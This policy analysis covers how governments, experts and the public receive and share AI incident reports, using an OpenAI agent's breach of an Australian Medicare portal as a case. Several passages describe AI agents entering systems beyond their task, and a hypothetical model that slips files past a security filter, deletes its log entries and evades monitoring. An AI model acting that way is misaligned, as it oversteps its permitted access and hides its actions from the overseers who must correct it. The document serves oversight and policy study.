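Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the inquiry staff had treated the matter as technical and so wrote to their technical counterparts instead of ministers.

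### Which delays sharing could have shortened

| Delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Closer monitoring of agents |
| From the internal record to the email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline for the company |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 9 days | Onward sharing |

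Faster sharing could have saved at most nine of the 92 days. Most of the delay came before the company sent its report, so a government that fixed only its own procedures would have left most of it in place. Closer monitoring seems to help. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to a later incident within 48 hours because it now watched its agents in real time.

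The nine days still matter because Services Australia could repair only its own portal. The agent had also tried to get medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and Dnews' *Για πρώτη φορά πράκτορας Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης υποκλέπτει κυβερνητικά δεδομένα* lists the institute as one of three other public bodies whose websites may have been affected. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cybersecurity, was better placed to warn agencies across the government. Dnews reports that Services Australia told the directorate five days after OpenAI's email.

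Services Australia had a sensible reason to wait, since an inbox that anyone can write to will receive false alarms. But Kwon's lesson about partial information applies to agencies too. If staff had sent a two-line alert marked "unconfirmed" when they found the email on 11 September, the directorate would have heard about it four days sooner and the AI Safety Institute about eight days sooner.

The office that receives a report should be responsible for telling the other public bodies, because it should know what each of them does. OpenAI wrote to the wrong address, and a company of its size could have telephoned someone, but a small foreign developer might not know that Australia has a cyber coordinator, a signals directorate and an AI institute, or which of them handles what.

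The breach was already public knowledge when the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime to them, according to a news report reposted by HeadTopics (*Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* overstated the recommendation by saying that the government would make companies report immediately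 when their models misbehave.

The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell how the review divided the blame between OpenAI and the agencies. Services Australia helped carry out the review, although its own handling of the email was also worth examining.

### The legal barrier in the BIS proposal

An American agency in the position of Services Australia might have found it harder to share information. Under the reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act would have protected everything companies submitted. According to the proposal in the Federal Register, the section prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing this information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Anyone who wilfully violates this prohibition can face a fine or up to a year in prison.

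There were good reasons for strict protection. BIS called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive", and CCIA welcomed the promise of confidentiality. But officials who could go to prison for sharing information improperly will probably share very little of it.

Giving a report to another federal agency might not have counted as disclosure. BIS carries out its industrial surveys at the request of the Defense Department, Homeland Security, NASA and others, so those agencies presumably receive BIS's analysis or the companies' own answers. The proposal didn't explain which BIS would share for AI. Giving a report to a state health department, a foreign government or a water company would more clearly have been disclosure.

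The test for exceptions would also have produced odd results. A report that a model could help to make a biological weapon bears directly on national defence, but a report that a model was unusually good at defrauding pensioners probably doesn't, so BIS would have struggled to justify sending the second report to a consumer protection agency. A president could make the necessary determination, but the proposal did not specify who else could, or how quickly.

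An unsolicited letter from an evaluator might have fallen outside section 705(d), in which case BIS could have forwarded it while the developer's own account of the same model stayed confidential.

### Criteria, tags and a clearing house

In its comment on the rule, IAPS suggested criteria for sharing, tags that send related reports to set recipients for a limited time and, most ambitiously, a clearing house. Its public summary doesn't list the criteria. Three questions would cover most cases: whether the recipient can reduce the harm, which details it needs to do so, and whether it can keep them safe. The second question is easy to neglect. For example, an agency that needs to warn hospitals about an attack doesn't need to know the size of the developer's next training run.

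Suppose a clearing house creates a tag for "AI agents that enter other people's computer systems", valid from 1 January to 30 June. At 9 a.m. on 3 March, a developer reports that its agent opened files on a state health department's website. An officer confirms that the report fits the tag, removes from each recipient's copy what that recipient doesn't need, and sends the copies out by 10 a.m.

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
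| --- | --- | --- |
| The state health department | Which system, when, and which files | Close the flaw and check for other damage |
| CISA | The same facts, and how the agent got in | Warn other states that use the same software |
| The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The model's version, its instructions and a record of its actions | Study why the agent exceeded its task |

That afternoon CISA replies that 11 other states use the same software. The clearing house adds this to the file, because a later report from one of those states may describe the same agent. It also tells the developer which agencies have its report. When the tag expires on 30 June, staff ask what each recipient did with the reports, and remove any agency that never opened them from the recipient list.

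A tag mainly reduces the number of decisions officials have to make. If 40 such reports arrived in six months and each went to three recipients, officials without a tag would have to approve 120 separate releases, which would take 60 working days at half a day of legal review each. With a tag, they approve the three recipients once and then look closely only at unusual reports.

Tags can also send a report to the wrong place, or to too few places. If the agent in the example had also copied its own weights to an outside server, that would be a more serious problem than the health department's files. Staff therefore need to be able to add a recipient or stop a release. A tag works only if an agency is ready to receive the reports, and O'Brien's group found that no agency was clearly responsible for deception and autonomy. Trying to list the recipients would at least reveal that gap before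 an emergency.

None of these remedies would have overridden section 705(d). A president could perhaps have made one determination for a whole tag, since the proposal's account of the section doesn't mention a separate decision on each report. Congress could settle the matter more securely. It did something similar for hacking in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which requires CISA to make the incident reports it receives available to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. Companies' duty to report under the act doesn't take effect until CISA issues detailed rules, which it hadn't finished by the end of 2025.

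A clearing house shouldn't become the only route for reports. O'Brien and colleagues describe their version as a minimum for information-sharing and expect agencies and companies to keep direct contacts too. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have done best to tell Services Australia and a central office at the same time.

### Choosing the recipients

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed four tests for a government body that receives safety reports from developers:

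- information security, meaning that it can protect highly sensitive material;
- technical competence, meaning that it can understand a report and draw conclusions from it;
- governance capacity, meaning that it has the resources and legal authority to respond;
- independence, meaning that it has the motivation to respond systematically and impartially.

They named several American candidates, including BIS, the National Security Council, CAISI (under its former name) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The table below is a rough attempt to apply the tests to those four.

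| Body | Information security | Technical competence | Governance capacity | Independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI | Has handled unreleased models | Strong on testing | Weak, because it can't give orders | Relies on developers' cooperation |
| BIS | Used to confidential business data | Stronger on chips than on models | Can demand information and restrict exports | Doesn't rely on developers' goodwill |
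| National Security Council | Strong | Borrows experts from agencies | Can coordinate the whole government | Serves the president of the day |
| FTC | Used to confidential business data | Limited on weapons and hacking | Can investigate and sue | Doesn't rely on developers' goodwill |

No single public body is strong in every relevant area. Kolt and colleagues suggest that information could be divided by subject, with cyber reports going to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. They also warn that governments will need time and talent to build up the necessary combination of skills.

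The tests suit a body that will hold whole reports or set policy, but they work poorly for a body that has itself been attacked. The state health department in the example might fail on technical competence, and perhaps on security too, but it still needs to know that someone has been in its files. It would be better to relax the tests as the content becomes less sensitive, so that any affected public body could receive the basic facts and only a few could see how an attack worked.

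It is hard to sort a report's contents by who should see them. Kolt and colleagues would share details of training and development only with governments, and information about risks and safeguards more widely. They concede that the two overlap, since a description of how a company makes its model safe may also reveal how it makes the model capable. An officer with an hour to edit a report will sometimes get this wrong. Each developer could therefore mark the most sensitive passages in advance, though the officer would be free to disagree.

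The Medicare case shows why independence matters. Services Australia was the right body to fix the portal, but a poor choice to decide who else should be told, because the report was partly about a weakness in its own security. A clearing house would face less embarrassment from sharing such a report. For the same reason, an agency that suffers an incident should have to pass the report on within a fixed time, even if its own investigation is unfinished.

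### Government laboratories as finders

Some public bodies find dangers themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI test frontier models, and developers have given both access before release. Each is part of a government department, so its staff don't need an outside reporting channel to reach officials.

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and can raise its concerns with the prime minister. In late November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for global limits on AI after the institute's experts told him that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control it, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), a digest that relayed a report in The Guardian. Few private evaluators could expect that access. But the warning was a general one. The details of a particular flaw should go to the National Cyber Security Centre, the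 usual recipient of reports on hacking in Britain, because a prime minister can't do much with them.

CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce said the center would coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. These are sensible recipients for findings about weapons and hacking, but the statement creates no duty to send them any particular finding and sets no deadline.

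Both laboratories rely largely on voluntary access, so a developer that disliked how widely they shared a finding could offer them less access next time. This risk is smaller than it is for private evaluators, because the developer also wants contracts and goodwill from the government. The access agreement should name the agencies that will receive serious findings, so that the developer knows before testing starts.

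One risk of sending findings to intelligence agencies is that they may prefer to keep software flaws secret. A model that can discover unknown flaws is valuable to an agency that breaks into foreign networks. In the United States, officials follow a formal process to weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for such uses. A state laboratory should therefore send every finding of this kind to an agency whose main job is defence, even if others also receive it.

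### Between states, countries and the EU

Governments also need to share reports with each other. Under SB 53, California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may send reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first give serious weight to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The rules are tighter for the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see.

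Foreign governments aren't on California's list. If a Californian developer reported that its agent had caused deaths in Australia, the state could tell the US federal government and hope that it told the Australian government. That extra step could easily take longer than the nine days the Medicare report took. The developer should also have to notify the affected government directly.

SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard counts as breaking the state law. This spares companies from reporting the same incident twice. But the federal standard need not require anyone to send reports to California, so the state could stop hearing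 about incidents. Before designating a standard, the office should get a written agreement that the federal agency will pass on copies of the reports.

The EU's AI Act sets rules for both reporting information and sharing it between public bodies. Under Article 75, a national authority investigating a high-risk product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, can send a reasoned request to the AI Office if it can't get the information it needs about the model inside. The Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

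That is fast enough for a dispute about compliance but far too slow for an attack in progress. The Act's confidentiality rules, in Article 78, allow faster action because they do not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. They also allow the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. California has no equivalent arrangement for sharing such information with Australia.

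### Leaks, penalties and staff

Sharing a report with more offices raises the chance of a leak. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each office holding a report has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 2% with one office, 5.9% with three and 18.3% with ten. An 18.3% risk would be unacceptable for a report that explains how to break into power stations.

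Splitting the report reduces the danger. If ten offices received a summary but only two held the technical file, the risk to that file would be about 4%. Recipients could also read reports on the encrypted platform that the Center for AI Policy wanted for collecting them, without keeping copies. Officials could then see who had opened each report, which would help trace leaks and might discourage them.

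Keeping a report secret within government also protects less than officials may hope, because the developer knows the facts too. While Australian agencies were working on the Medicare breach, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready, and limiting who in government saw the report would not have prevented that.

Companies' fear of penalties is harder to dismiss. If a developer reports a problem to a technical institute to get it fixed, the report may reach a prosecutor, and the developer will then disclose less next time. This is a real concern with Kolt's list because it includes the FTC, which can sue. If every report automatically went to such an agency, companies would have lawyers draft all of them.

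As a compromise, the 2022 cyber law generally bars federal and state agencies from using information obtained solely from a company's report to CISA to take enforcement action against that company, but they can still act on evidence they find themselves. For AI, the protection should cover only honest reports made on time, and shouldn't cover a company that hid an incident. Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI's report on the Medicare portal would have been due by about 15 August, so its email of 10 September would not have been protected. Australia appears to be heading in this direction, since the report on HeadTopics says companies that report promptly can expect some relief from penalties.

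This would mean leaving enforcement agencies off most tags. They could still ask the clearing house for a report when investigating a death or a suspected cover-up, and the clearing house would record the request and the reason for it.

Indiscriminate sharing makes the shortage of staff worse than it has to be. O'Brien and colleagues expected up to 1,000 reports a year. If the clearing house sent each report to six agencies, and each agency spent an hour on it, the agencies would spend 6,000 hours a year, equivalent to more than three full-time jobs. If tags cut the average to two agencies per report, they would spend 2,000 hours, or little more than one full-time job.

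Some delays have little to do with how many staff an agency has. Services Australia had a cybersecurity centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI's email sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Forwarding that inbox's emails to the centre would have cost almost nothing.

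## What civil society and the public may see of the reports

Public bodies can pass reports to one another, but academics, campaigners and the public see much less. California and New York will give them at most an annual summary without company names, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require a summary of incidents.

Few people want governments to publish every report in full, because some reports will explain how to do something dangerous. Most of the disagreement is about which parts outsiders could safely read, and when.

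### A tier for vetted experts

Kolt and colleagues divide what developers would report into three categories, each with its own readers:

| Category | Examples | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and deployment | Architecture, training data, computing power, planned training runs, how customers use the model | Government bodies |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government bodies, participating developers, independent experts |
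| Mitigations | Safeguards in the model, security standards, staff and customer screening, audits | Government bodies, participating developers, independent experts |

The general public has no access tier. Developers get access only if they submit reports themselves, which gives each of them a reason to join.

The experts would come from universities and civil society groups. Besides reading roughly what participating developers read, they would advise officials on what developers should have to report. They would have to meet three conditions:

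- they can keep information highly secure;
- they have significant expertise in a field relevant to the risk, especially one where the government lacks it;
- they have a "security mindset", meaning that they are able and inclined to notice how someone could exploit an AI system or its surroundings.

Kolt and colleagues call these experts independent but don't list independence among the conditions, though they require it of government bodies. They should list it, because people in this field often change employers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, had 13 authors and five advisers. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it, one co-author had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and there is nothing improper about them. But an expert who had read several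 companies' incident files and then joined one of their competitors would take that knowledge along. The office could require experts to declare their funding and wait a year before working for a developer, though this would shrink an already small pool of experts.

### One incident report and its readers

Suppose a developer discovers on 3 May 2027 that its model copied files past a security filter during internal use and deleted the log entries, as in the earlier hypothetical. The model got past the filter by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in file-transfer software that many other companies also use. The developer decides that this is a critical safety incident and reports it to California by the 18 May deadline.

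Kolt and colleagues list the cybersecurity information that each tier would receive. Applied to a full file on this incident, and compared with what SB 53 gives the public, their list works out roughly like this:

| Part of the file | Government | Participating developers and experts | The public, under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training hardware, data sets, cloud provider and data centre | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
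| What the model did | Full account | Full account, perhaps without the developer's name | At most an anonymous entry in an annual report |
| The flaw in the file-transfer software | Full details | A description | Probably nothing |
| Tests of the model's hacking ability | Results | Results | A summary, if a large developer releases the model |
| New monitoring and access controls | All of it | Standards and procedures | Whatever the developer puts in its safety framework |

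The flaw in the file-transfer software is hard to categorize. A developer's list of known vulnerabilities in the software it uses to build models would go only to government, while a description of any new vulnerability that a model discovers would go to all three groups. If the developer used the file-transfer software for training, the flaw would belong in both categories. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge such overlaps but don't offer a precise rule for separating the categories.

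Setting when each group may see the details would work better in this case than refining the definition. Until the software's maker has fixed the flaw, only the maker and a cybersecurity agency need the details. Once users have installed the fix, there is little reason to withhold them from experts or even the public.

The public would have to wait until at least 1 January 2028, eight months after the discovery. The annual report might then say that one developer's model had evaded monitoring during internal use. Another company couldn't tell from that sentence which of its own logs to check. An expert who read the fuller account in May could have started testing whether other models behaved the same way.

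### What the law makes public

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, or reports from employees. The California Legislature explained that these documents might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

That is a good reason to withhold how the model beat the filter, at least for a few months, but a poor one for withholding the date of the incident five years later. The exemption never expires, and it covers whole reports, including those sent in by members of the public, who remain free to publish their own. The statute doesn't require the office to publish incident reports, but it doesn't expressly forbid the office from publishing one on its own initiative.

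Starting in 2027, the office will send the Legislature and the governor an annual report, which must be "anonymized and aggregated". The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general will produce a similar report about what employees have disclosed. Readers won't learn which models pose a threat, as CalMatters pointed out.

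The first edition may contain very little because California defines incidents so narrowly. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, SB 53, called its omission of the Hugging Face break-in a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

New York's annual reports start a year later, in 2028. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* allows them to include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as well as recommended changes to the law. The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. It can consider requiring the publication of further information, including information about past incidents, so New York could start publishing accounts of those incidents without a new statute.

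New York also exempts filed reports from its freedom-of-information law, but the exemption for summaries of internal risk appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. California's version has the correct reference, so New York probably copied the text without renumbering it. A journalist could try to use the mistake to obtain the summaries, but a court would probably protect them because the Act elsewhere provides for developers to submit them confidentially.

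The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. It does not require anyone to publish a developer's incident reports. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

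Europeans can ask for Commission documents under a general access law, Regulation 1049/2001. It has no blanket exemption for AI incident reports comparable to the American exemptions. But the Commission can refuse a request if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A request for a recent incident report would probably fail.

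### Anonymity among a few companies

Removing a company's name protects it only if many other companies could have had the same incident. New York's list of developers will show readers how few there are. For example, the list might name six companies, and the annual report might describe an incident in which an internal coding agent evaded monitoring in the spring. A reader who knows nothing else has a one in six chance of guessing the company. If only three of the six used coding agents widely, the chance rises to one in three. If newspapers reported in May that one of those three had suddenly switched off its agents, most readers would conclude that the incident happened there.

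Companies can guess which developer an anonymised report describes more easily than the public can, because each knows whether the incident was its own. Experts also have an advantage. Kolt and colleagues note that readers may recognise a developer from the tests it ran, so they would give government bodies the real names and use anonymised versions only for other developers and experts.

If the office removed enough detail that nobody could identify the company, the entry would be almost useless. Aggregation doesn't help either when there is only one incident.

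Anonymity can also be unfair to companies that had no incident. If customers know that one of six developers lost control of a model, they may suspect all six. The other five could deny it. The company responsible couldn't lawfully deny it, but it could decline to comment, as an innocent company might.

For serious incidents, delaying publication of the developer's name would work better than withholding it permanently. The office could name the developer once the developer had fixed the problem or after 180 days, whichever came first, and would have to give a reason for waiting longer. The entry could also credit the developer for reporting on time, which an anonymous summary can't do. Near misses could stay anonymous, because companies can most easily keep quiet about mistakes that hurt nobody.

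### Catching false and missing statements

The simplest argument for wider access is that outsiders notice things officials miss. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a governance framework that committed it to assess every new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

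OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them, which makes 12 missing ratings. The company had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which, according to the Midas Project, has no category for loss of control. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It described the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as explaining how its practices meet regulatory requirements.

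Whether or not this was a breach, the Midas Project could find the gap only because the documents were public. If a developer publicly claimed to monitor all its agents but told the state in a confidential filing that one had run unmonitored for a week, only officials could notice the contradiction.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. As Ziosi describes it, California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and relies on government bodies to verify the companies' claims. If those bodies lack the time or skill, nobody else can check the confidential part of the reports.

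Companies can fairly object that a published report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Neither state's frontier AI law lets private parties sue for the penalties it sets, but a business harmed by a rogue agent could still sue under ordinary law and quote the report. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal safe harbours, like those in environmental and financial regulation, for companies that take part in reporting.

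A narrow protection would be enough. A court could refuse to accept the report itself as proof of fault but still let the injured business demand the developer's logs and question its staff. The developer would then be no worse off for reporting, and the victim no worse off than if the report had stayed secret. A developer that filed a false report should lose the protection.

### Expertise, hazards and trade secrets

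Outsiders may also understand a report better than the officials who receive it. An emergency office could have excellent planners but nobody able to judge whether an AI-designed virus would spread. An outside virologist could judge this, but would need more detail than an annual summary provides.

The same report could help someone build the virus. True information that causes harm when it reaches the wrong reader is called an information hazard. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept reports and that even the intended recipients could misuse them. Their plan would still give experts the results of tests on whether a model can explain how to acquire a dangerous pathogen or synthesize it from start to finish.

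In most cases the virologist needs to know which steps the model solved and how reliably, but not to see its answers. If the answers mattered, the virologist could read them in a secure room at the office and take no copies. This would also help small civil society groups, which could rarely afford to store such material safely. A cybersecurity expert would have no reason to see the biological file.

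Trade secrets are less of a problem for incident reports than for other filings. Under the plan, a report would describe the dangerous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Descriptions of safeguards are more valuable commercially, yet Kolt and colleagues would share them with competing developers, who have far more to gain from them than an independent expert such as a university biologist. On trade-secret grounds, at least, sharing information with independent experts is easier to justify than sharing it with other companies.

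The EU already has a system for vetting outside experts in another field. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator, called a digital services coordinator, decides who qualifies. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation, which can include some civil society groups that do scientific research;
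- be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research;
- show that they can protect the data;
- need the data to study systemic risks in the EU, or how well platforms reduce them;
- publish their results free of charge.

The platform can't refuse outright, but it has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request. It can do so if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets, and it must propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

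This procedure would suit AI reports well. A regulator does the vetting, so a company can't exclude its critics, and a concern about trade secrets leads to a discussion of the form of access. The conditions also include independence, which Kolt and colleagues left out.

The data are less comparable. Researchers usually want large sets of platform data, where the main danger is a breach of users' privacy, but a single page from an AI report could be more dangerous than any of those datasets. The duty to publish would also need adjusting, so that an expert can publish conclusions about a developer's safety and the office can remove a hazardous method from the text but not a criticism.

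Europe's experience also suggests that access takes time and enforcement. The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest platforms. There is still little evidence of what researchers can discover this way. Article 40 separately gives researchers a right to data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing this access. It found that X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently.

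### Checking the regulator

Outside readers could also tell whether the office was doing its job. In the example of the deleted logs, the annual report might look the same whether officials investigated within a day or never opened the file.

The office could let people check much of how it handles reports without publishing any company's secrets. Besides the number of reports it received, it could publish each year how long it took to reply, how many reports it passed to other agencies, and how many it closed without action. A state auditor could read a sample of the confidential files to check that staff had handled them properly. Legislators could ask for these measures now, and they would cost little.

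A harder objection to publishing the contents of reports is that developers will write less candidly if everyone can read them. Kolt and colleagues add that a legal duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously. The Hiroshima framework and an American pollution register offer some evidence on how companies behave when they know the public will read their reports.

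### Open publication under the Hiroshima framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage risk. The OECD will publish the submitted reports on its website, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, and there is no confidential version for regulators.

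For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all 24 first-round submissions made by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed some of the people involved. Most answers in the submissions were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most didn't clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned.

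The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused more on models. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and linked to their own policy documents instead of answering.

That partly supports the objection about candour. But the questions also invited vague answers, because many asked only whether an organisation did something, not how. No outside body had to verify the answers either. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest to the accuracy of their own reports. Better questions would probably have produced better answers, even in public reports.

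Bogen and colleagues found that writing the reports could also help organisations clarify who was responsible for what and identify gaps in their policies. A public report can therefore be useful to the company that writes it even if outside readers learn little. But when researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, they met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports.

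The OECD launched a simpler and more structured version on 28 May 2026, with different questions for those who build models and those who use them. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and a preparatory school, according to the OECD (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, although they could still submit reports. Wide participation is welcome, but it doesn't help much with the few companies whose incidents would matter most.

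The comparison with SB 53 is limited because the Hiroshima reports cover general practices, which are easier to describe vaguely than details of a specific incident, such as the date on which a model deleted its logs.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

Since 1989, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has published figures on the toxic chemicals that individual plants release. Congress created this program, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Plants above certain thresholds must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. A company can withhold a chemical's specific identity as a trade secret if it justifies the claim, but it must still report the quantity. SB 53 lets developers redact far more from the documents they publish.

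James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) tested whether investors learned anything from the first release, on 19 June 1989. It compared the share prices that day of 436 listed companies in the data with the prices that general market movements would have predicted. The companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

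These studies suggest that companies respond to published figures even when no new rule forces them to. The evidence that share prices fell is stronger than the evidence that the air became cleaner. The companies whose share prices fell may have been those with the most pollution to cut, or those that regulators were already watching.

Later work raised doubts about the reported reductions. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared companies' reports with measurements from the EPA's own air monitors. Large reported falls in emissions did not always match falls in measured concentrations, and the figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially unreliable. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) examined Massachusetts plants that had stopped reporting because they had dropped below the thresholds. Such plants can still pollute,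 but their emissions are no longer counted. Bennear estimated that this could account for as much as 40% of the state's apparent decline in toxic releases.

AI developers could keep incidents out of their reports in a similar way. California doesn't count deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, so a company could be tempted to describe a model's deception as part of such a test. Pollution researchers could check the reports against air monitors, but only evaluators and employees offer a comparable check on what happens inside an AI developer.

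The inventory's effect on share prices is also a weak guide to the effect that reports on AI would have. A privately owned developer has no daily share price, and an incident at a small division of a huge company may not move one. Thousands of plants report measurable quantities every year, which makes rankings possible, whereas six developers might report three incidents between them. Ranking developers by incidents reported would reward those that looked least carefully, because a company that reported none might be the safest of the six or the worst at noticing trouble.

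Better figures to publish would be how long a company took to detect each incident and how long it then took to report it. OpenAI was slow at both in the Medicare case. A developer that found a similar breach in two days would want people to know. A company could improve its figures by monitoring its models more closely, but also by misstating when an incident began, so someone would still have to check the logs.
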